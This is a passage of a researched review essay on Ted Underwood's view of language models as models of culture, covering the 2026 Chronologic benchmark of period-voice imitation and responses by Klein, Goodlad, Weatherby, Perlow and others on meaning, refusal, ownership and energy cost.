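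They consider two remedies. One is steering, in which researchers find a model's internal feature for a concept and turn it up. Anthropic did this with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting version of Claude kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. Being a nineteenth-century abolitionist is far more complicated than a bridge, and nobody has yet shown that steering can recover it. The other is to train on a bounded corpus, as the makers of Talkie-1930 did by using only texts from before 1931. But those texts disagree with each other and span many decades. When Nelson and Einhorn questioned Talkie in June 2026, its outlook often seemed closer to the late nineteenth century than to 1930.

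*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a larger test of both approaches. It has 866 questions drawn from 187 texts dated 1831 to 1930, and each question specifies a point of view. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have answered in 1922. The real answer credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One wrong answer, from an 1882 British colonial report, credits Macaulay. Both are authentic period prose, so a model can't succeed by matching the style of the period alone.

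The results partly overturn the conclusion of 2025. When models wrote their own answers to the questions that called for a passage of period writing, GPT-4o scored 26.0 out of 100 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, while real period answers average 90. The version of Talkie adapted for conversation scored 32.9. GPT-4o's prose sounded 79 years too modern on average, and GPT-6 Astra's only 4. The stated point of view also mattered, since GPT-5.4 dropped from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers attached the wrong one. So a single large model can now respond to date and social position from a prompt, much as Underwood had hoped.

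It still tends towards caricature. Underwood and colleagues found characters in novels saying "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women who were exaggeratedly pious. The scores also come largely from another language model, Claude, acting as judge. Human readers generally agreed with its rankings, but when one model led another by ten points, they preferred its answer only about 5 percentage points more often than chance.

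Talkie did better on a different measure, which is closer to what a historian would want from a map. The researchers checked whether each model gave the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. A model that did this well would let a historian see how likely a piece of advice from a 1910 etiquette book was in other decades, countries or genres. On the questions about period writing, Talkie did this 24.9% of the time, compared with 8.8% for a much larger modern model, Qwen 2.5 72B. Underwood and colleagues consider none of the models good enough for such research yet. The success of GPT-5.6 also doesn't resolve the complaint about lost diversity, because one convincing answer in the voice of a Victorian clergyman doesn't show that a model could produce the range of answers a hundred clergymen would have given.

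### From models of culture to cultural automation

Underwood has widened his claim about what humanists can offer. In *The Impact of Language Models on the Humanities, and Vice-Versa*, a comment for *Nature Computational Science*, Underwood (2025) acknowledges that many humanists are sceptical of the models and worried about their effects on universities. But he adds that others are trying to steer the technology towards "a more flexible, contextual representation of written culture".

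He develops this in the opening chapter of Brodén and Samuelsson's *Flows & Frictions* (2026), a collection on AI and historical media, where he calls generative AI "cultural automation". Shared patterns such as genres and ways of explaining things normally affect the world only when a person uses them. They stay as the printer set them in a printing press, but in a language model they combine and shape the output directly, often in ways the user didn't expect. Underwood compares this to industrial automation, where a sensor or governor takes over from a worker's hand without becoming a person.

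Underwood has since changed his position on agency. In 2021 he contrasted culture with intention and treated the question of whether software has intentions as a distraction. By 2026 he was criticising social scientists, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, for separating culture from agency too sharply. He now describes agency as a continuum that runs from a tree stump through hammers, cars and operating systems. This view fits the AI agents of 2026 better than his earlier one did.

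He also argues that AI researchers define culture too narrowly. They usually test for it by asking about food, etiquette or values in different countries, and treat everything else a model does as plain capability. But an instruction manual is a cultural form too, even if manuals look much the same in Japan and France. As evidence, Underwood cites Joseph Moxon's *Mechanick Exercises*, a guide to trades from 1677–1680 that had labelled diagrams but no step-by-step instructions, a way of explaining things that people still had to invent. Developers who filter training data for "quality" are also choosing between genres, topics and social groups. Historians could help design tests of creativity or clarity, because standards for both change over time.

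The argument about manuals is persuasive. But Underwood allows that even mathematical proofs are cultural practices in this broad sense. If so, a model of culture can also be a model of much of what people call intelligence, and the choice he offered in 2021 between modelling culture and modelling intelligence mostly disappears.

### The dangers

Underwood thought that treating models as maps of culture gave people more reason to worry about them. He called the reinforcement of existing biases "the mildest possible example" of the harm they could do. He mainly feared that deepfakes would help create sealed-off subcultures. His science-fiction post gives the example of QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, whose followers had built a parallel world without much help from AI. A model that can fill in the unvisited parts of a culture can also supply a false world with endless photographs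 and documents, and he feared such worlds would become "almost impenetrable".

The evidence on this is mixed. The narrow range of answers that Nelson and Einhorn describe suggests that a model left to its defaults will make people more alike. Underwood also cites research showing that words ChatGPT favours have become more common in human speech. Neither finding rules out sealed subcultures, because a group that wants one can fine-tune or prompt a model to create it. Underwood and his co-authors spent only $29.50 fine-tuning a model to imitate 1914.

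He also worried about control by a few large companies. In 2021 he took some comfort from groups such as EleutherAI, which was building open versions of language models, but wrote that the danger of oligopoly was "by no means behind us". He could imagine models of culture "locked down as IP for Netflix", or fans using them to rework plots and gender roles. In his chapter for Brodén and Samuelsson he describes a more direct threat, that billionaires will shape models for their own ends, and cites Elon Musk's attempts to reshape the chatbot Grok. He notes that this reverses a common fear of the twentieth century. Critics then thought that film studios and record companies had made culture too vast for anyone to steer, but a model is small enough to steer. Whether that is good depends on who can do it, and Underwood hopes that ordinary readers and viewers will tune their own models. The *Chronologic*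 results are not encouraging for that hope, since OpenAI's models gave the most convincing answers and outsiders can't easily measure the probabilities inside them.

Underwood compared models to movable type to make a point about who gets to judge them. Gene splicing could remain one profession's ethical question for a time because that profession controlled the tools. He thought models were too easy to copy for that, so judging them would take decades and involve everyone. This is in tension with his fear of oligopoly. If a few firms control the best models, a government can regulate those firms, as it never could regulate every printer in Europe. Regulation is harder when anyone can copy the models, but the firms then have less power. Both situations now exist, since companies control the strongest models while small ones are within reach of a university department.

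Underwood expected the debate to cover renewable energy too. In his note against comparing carbon footprints, he predicts that the winner of such a contest "will almost certainly be British Petroleum". This is a fair point about blaming individuals, but it doesn't address the charge in "Stochastic Parrots" that the people harmed by ever larger models are not the people who benefit from them. Cleaner electricity would reduce the harm without changing who benefits. Underwood's plan to train many models would use more energy than training one of the same size, although historical models can be small. GPT-1914, for example, needed eight processors for 90 hours.

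## How humanists and critical AI scholars responded

Underwood's essay seems to have drawn no published reply from Bender or anyone else. The organisers had asked McMillan-Major and Mitchell to respond live at the roundtable, but the event page of Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities lists only the speakers, and no recording or report of their remarks appears to be public. Many scholars have taken sides in the same dispute, usually without mentioning Underwood, though a few discuss his later work.

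Bender has continued to defend the paper. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender writes that its subject was the drive for ever larger language models, at a time when people mostly weren't using them to produce text. Good Internet's *The House of Polly* quotes Bender restating the central claim that understanding is a mapping from language to something outside it, and that a system that learns only from linguistic form can't acquire one. This repeats Bender and Koller's definition, so it doesn't answer Underwood's question of whether all meaning is of that kind. Good Internet objects that a latent space gives a model some access to the mapping. That is most plausible for a model like CLIP, which learns from pictures as well as captions.

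### Klein on refusal

Klein wrote *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?* for the same roundtable as Underwood, but its main text does not discuss his essay. In their book *Data Feminism*, Klein and Catherine D'Ignazio had argued that data science could still be made to serve the people it had harmed. Google's dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell made Klein less sure. She asks whether large language models are a "limit case", too big and too compromised for humanities scholars to accept. She has no definite answer yet, but makes three assertions.

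Klein's first assertion is that "there is no outside of unequal power". The retailer Target can work out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, but there isn't enough medical data to predict whether she is at risk of dying in childbirth. Literary collections aren't exempt either, since the digital library HathiTrust reflects what large research libraries chose to buy. Klein's second assertion is that this inequality shapes all technology. Topic modelling, a method for finding themes in large collections of text, began with American intelligence agencies that needed to scan foreign news quickly.

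Klein's third point is that refusal is "a generative act". Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had found high error rates in software that guessed people's gender from photographs, especially for dark-skinned women. Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called for a ban on facial recognition rather than better training data, because more accurate software would probably lead to more policing of Black and brown people. In Klein's other example, the team behind ml5.js, a machine-learning library for web programmers, found racist language in its sample word-embedding model. They removed the model, which left the whole library unusable until they could train another.

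These examples don't transfer easily to literary history. The ml5.js team controlled what it withdrew, but a historian who declines to use a commercial chatbot doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Buolamwini could name the use she wanted to prevent, while a model of Edwardian prose has no obvious use in policing. Klein makes a better argument when she points out that universities depend on technology companies for data, computing power and often funding. She doubts that a community could own and govern enough text to train a large model, or that a company would let outsiders manage the budget for one.

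Klein also raises a doubt about Underwood's research proposal. MacBERTh, a model for historians, was trained on texts written between 1450 and 1950, a span far longer than scholars would treat as one period. Scholars could fine-tune it on a narrower collection, but Klein asks how they would measure the effect. Underwood and his co-authors later partly answered this question with their dating program and expert readers.

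They have less to offer on another of Klein's questions, how to amplify a single dissenting voice rather than merely absorb it. A model can now write from a stated point of view, but only if somebody recorded that point of view. Klein cites the historian Jessica Marie Johnson's idea of "null values", spaces that scholars hold open for people who certainly existed but whose stories are lost. A model asked to speak for such a person will produce fluent text even though it has no record of their views to draw on.

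### Models for Spanish

*On Spanish-Speaking Parrots*, by the third speaker, del Rio Riande, is about the dominance of English and names Underwood only as a fellow panellist. Spanish has the second-most native speakers of any language, but most research on language technology is in English, and multilingual versions often work less well.

Two Spanish models appeared in July 2021. The National Library of Spain built MarIA from 59 terabytes of archived web pages, which a supercomputer reduced to 201 million clean documents. Its larger version had 355 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3. Del Rio Riande, who works in Buenos Aires, was suspicious of how it would handle the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay. She was more hopeful about BERTIN, which programmers, linguists and digital humanists built together with funding for ten days. She thought it showed that small teams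 could enter a field that large companies and institutions in the global North had kept to themselves.

BERTIN had the same regional problem. Javier de la Rosa, one of its mentors, told her that the team had considered bias only as an afterthought. They then found that the model preferred the vocabulary of Spain, such as "coche" for a car, to the "auto" or "carro" of Latin America. But he added that "not all biases are bad", since developers could deliberately over-represent a neglected variety of Spanish to make a model better at it. This is very close to Underwood's case for many biased models, though he emphasizes what a historian could learn from them, while del Rio Riande emphasizes who can afford to build them and whether others may inspect and reuse them.

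Some later evidence supports separate models. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites research that compared models trained on different languages and found more stable associations for concrete concepts than for abstract ones. A model built mostly from English might therefore handle "table" well enough but "honour" badly. The best reply is that one large model can now adopt many viewpoints on request, as GPT-5.6 did with historical ones, though this may not work equally well for the Spanish of Buenos Aires.

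### Language as a system or as an action

Scholars in critical AI studies, which examines AI in relation to power, labour, language and social harm, had discussed the Parrots paper before Underwood did. According to the programme of Critical AI (2021), a group at Rutgers University, Katherine Bode and Matthew Stone led a workshop on the paper on 7 October 2021, two weeks before his post. Bode studies literary history at the Australian National University, and Stone is a computer scientist at Rutgers. The programme lists "the mistaken belief" that software like GPT-3 truly understands language as one of the field's problems. The Princeton centre recommended the workshop recording as background to its own roundtable in the notice for its *Machine Learning + Humanities Working Group*.

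The two sides overlapped from the start. Underwood cites Bode in support of his argument, and Stone, together with Stojnić, later argued that chatbots produce meaningful language.

Lauren Goodlad, a scholar of Victorian literature at Rutgers who organised the workshop series with Bode and Baden Pailthorpe, has since developed the fullest theoretical case against positions like Underwood's. In *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, she attacks the version of literary theory on which "The Empirical Triumph of Theory" relies, though she doesn't name Underwood. Saussure had concentrated on *langue*, the system of language, and set aside *parole*, its use. Goodlad argues that literary critics in the 1980s inherited this preference, learning to think of language as finished texts to be read and leaving the act of writing to other departments. She calls this habit "legacy poststructuralism".

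Goodlad thinks it also misstates the views of the theorists it claims to follow. The Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin and his circle complained that Saussure had separated language from dialogue. Jacques Derrida, whom critics often invoke against the authority of authors, said in 1971 that communication depends on "my intention of saying something meaningful". He was interested in the gap between that intention and the marks on the page, but he did not deny that the intention exists.

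Goodlad disputes the idea that a language model makes *langue* visible. She compares the model instead to the "distributional hypothesis" of mid-century linguistics, in which the contexts where a word appears are a guide to its meaning. *What Large Language Models Know*, from the UVA School of Data Science, supports this comparison by tracing the design of word embeddings to the same hypothesis. *Langue* is an idealised whole, whereas a model is a statistical product of particular data that human workers have then heavily adjusted. In *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026), a University of California Press interview, Goodlad adds that models train on signifiers, the forms of words, and never on signs, which join a form to a concept. She prefers Derrida's phrase *vouloir-dire*, literally "the desire to say", to the word "intention".

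Underwood has some good replies. The training text is itself *parole*, since it consists largely of things people wrote for a purpose. He had also conceded in 2023 that predicting words wasn't enough and that models had to make inferences about speakers. Models also seem to pick up habits of active language use. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024) examines Sydney, the early chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, and concludes that the underlying model had apparently learned cultural conventions of conversation, including politeness and repetition.

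Goodlad is much more persuasive about teaching. If students learn to think by writing, a chatbot's essay can be meaningful and still teach them nothing. Underwood's account of collective meaning doesn't help with this problem. Goodlad is less convincing about the technology's progress. She said in August 2026 that AI companies were "doing their best to create the perception" of rapid change, less than a month before OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

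In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) make a related objection. They deny that a natural language is a distinct and complete thing whose essential features a model could capture, and they reject the assumption that data can capture all of it. This is a problem for anyone who says a model contains English, but less of one for Underwood, who expects every model to be a partial view from one collection of texts.

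### The forum and its readers

The 2023 *Critical Inquiry* forum *Again Theory* began instead with the old dispute among literary critics over authors' intentions. Matthew Kirschenbaum wrote the introduction, Lisa Siraganian contributed "On Accidental and Parasitic Language", and Hannes Bajohr contributed "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach". Underwood also contributed, but the forum was not a response to his 2021 essay.

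Siraganian makes the case for intention in a separate essay, *Against Theory, now with bots!*, whose subtitle calls intentionless speech a "persistent fallacy". One of her targets is Collins and Skover's legal theory that the First Amendment should protect "robotic speech" because its recipients find it meaningful and useful. Siraganian thinks the debate over intention has made little progress since Knapp and Michaels mapped it out in 1982. A company might use a theory like Collins and Skover's to claim constitutional protection for words that nobody meant. Underwood's best reply would be that whether words have meaning is a separate question from whether the law protects them, since a forged cheque has a clear meaning but no legal protection.

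Katz, a writing teacher, found the forum's focus on intention too narrow and preferred Underwood's contribution because it suggested what people might do with machine text. He also gives an example that supports Underwood. A student trying to please a teacher imitates academic prose and patches the gaps they notice, but misses the high-school commonplaces still in the essay. The teacher's explanation of what the essay is doing may be the best reading of it, but the student would not recognise it as what they meant. Katz still holds that the student has a minimal kind of intention, that of writing in order to be read, whatever the teacher makes of the essay.

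Underwood's warmest reception came in *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association. In *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, Perlow (2024) discusses the 2023 piece, though not the 2021 essay, and draws a stronger conclusion from it. Perlow thinks it is a greater mistake to suppose that our own selves have nothing to do with the mechanical side of language than to see consciousness in a machine's text.

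### Weatherby and the social scientists

Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German at New York University, comes closest to Underwood's view of language. His book *Language Machines* (2025) argues that language models bear out the structuralism of Saussure and his successors. He explains the argument in an interview with Robin Manley, without mentioning Underwood. He mainly criticizes "remainder humanism", the habit of conceding that machines can do something and then insisting that people do it "better or more truly". He thinks Bender fell into it by retreating to the speaker's intent once machines could write fluently. He accuses people who fear or celebrate superintelligence of the same mistake, since they ask what little will be left to humans.

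Weatherby argues that meaning comes from the whole system of signs before it comes from reference to things. Training compresses an enormous amount of text into a matrix of numbers, and each query samples that matrix. He describes this as the first quantitative access, though partial and imperfect, to a "cultural totality". He calls the output real language and rejects the term "synthetic text" because he considers all text synthetic.

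Underwood wants many models of particular cultures, whereas Weatherby is interested in what one huge model reveals about language in general. Weatherby also suspects that models heavily favour present-day meanings. He thinks this fits Saussure's approach, which set history aside to study a language as it stands. Underwood found the same bias in GPT-4o's imitations of an author of 1914, but he considered it a defect to fix.

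Weatherby notes that people can't reliably tell machine prose from human prose, and he takes this as evidence that models have captured language "along its most essential axis". This is the weakest part of his case. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment also fooled its correspondent until she needed help fighting off a bear, so their theory predicts the same result in ordinary conversation. Weatherby also dismisses superintelligence as "an event that is not occurring", which is much harder to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026.

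Some social scientists have reached a similar view by another route. In 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans published an article in *Science* whose title is its thesis, "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies". Underwood has complained in print that Gopnik separates culture too sharply from agency. The separation is an awkward way to describe a system that can plan and carry out a day's work, though the best defence of it is that it discourages people from treating a chatbot as a person.

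In *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, Bunz (2026) takes a position between the two camps. She accepts that models calculate meaning, but argues that their calculation sits "fundamentally differently in our world" from human meaning, even when the two look alike. Her article covers the first generation of models built on the transformer, the design behind BERT and GPT-3.

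### Ownership, consent and cost

Someone could accept everything Underwood says about meaning and still think that scholars should not work with the models. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2026) shows how separate these two questions are. Eight scholars wrote the paper, which first appeared in 2025. Johnson (2026), one of the eight, explains that the revision added practical steps for researchers and updated the claims.

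Klein and colleagues' first claim, "Models make words, but people make meaning", sounds like Bender's position, but they treat the absence of intention as essential mainly for understanding conversation. For other purposes they turn to Barthes and later theorists, much as Underwood does, and recommend studying what a model's output reveals about the cultures behind it. They also say AI researchers should specify whether "culture" means a group of people or the things a group makes. Like Underwood, they don't expect any dataset to be free of bias. They cite him as an early commentator on generative AI and praise his plan to train a model entirely on nineteenth-century writing.

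Klein and colleagues cite that project as one example of their claim that bigger models are not always better. Underwood's later results only partly support this, because Talkie beat a much larger model on one measure but GPT-5.6 wrote far more convincing answers. Klein and colleagues also write that companies are paying exponentially more for "minimal gains in performance". That describes 2026 poorly, since models moved on that year to tasks that take people a full day or more.

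Their arguments about consent are harder to answer, and one of them complicates Underwood's picture of fans reworking stories with their own models. Klein and colleagues point out that people who write fan fiction often belong to close communities and expect some privacy, even though they post on the open web. A model that can write in their style was probably trained on their stories without their consent. Books from before 1914 raise fewer such problems because their copyright has mostly expired, but old archives also hold records of people who never consented to appear in them.

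Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that when a community's writing is left out, researchers can't use the model to learn about that community. They prefer to let communities decide. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, has developed a licence that keeps its language model and training data under Māori control. This partly answers Klein's 2021 doubt about whether a community could govern a model, though not for the largest models. Meanwhile, academic access to texts is getting worse in some cases. HathiTrust lets scholars analyse copyrighted books without copying them, but Klein and colleagues report that this service will close at the end of 2026.

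Perlow opposes using copyright as a defence against AI companies. He recalls that twenty years ago many on the American left mocked the band Metallica for suing the file-sharing service Napster, and some of the same people now want courts to stop AI companies from training on books. He asks how training differs in principle from entering a library, reading a few books and leaving with the knowledge they contain. One difference is that a reader doesn't then sell millions of people a service that competes with the authors. Perlow also has little sympathy for the companies, and recommends public datasets along with hacking and pirating the companies' models.

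He also argues that energy use and badly paid labour are urgent problems but not unique to AI. Social media companies already relied on poorly paid moderators. He cites an estimate by the economist Akhil Rao that the water used to produce one quarter-pound hamburger would cover about 17,000 ChatGPT queries. He adds that using one flight's worth of energy to train a model is trivial when tens of thousands of aircraft cross North America every day.

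The comparison with a flight is misleading because that figure was for the smaller BERT model. The comparison with a hamburger is fairer for a person who asks a chatbot a few questions, but less useful for 2026, when a single project can keep thousands of agents running for days. Neither comparison addresses the complaint in "Stochastic Parrots" about who bears the harm, since the fact that beef does more damage doesn't help people in the Maldives.
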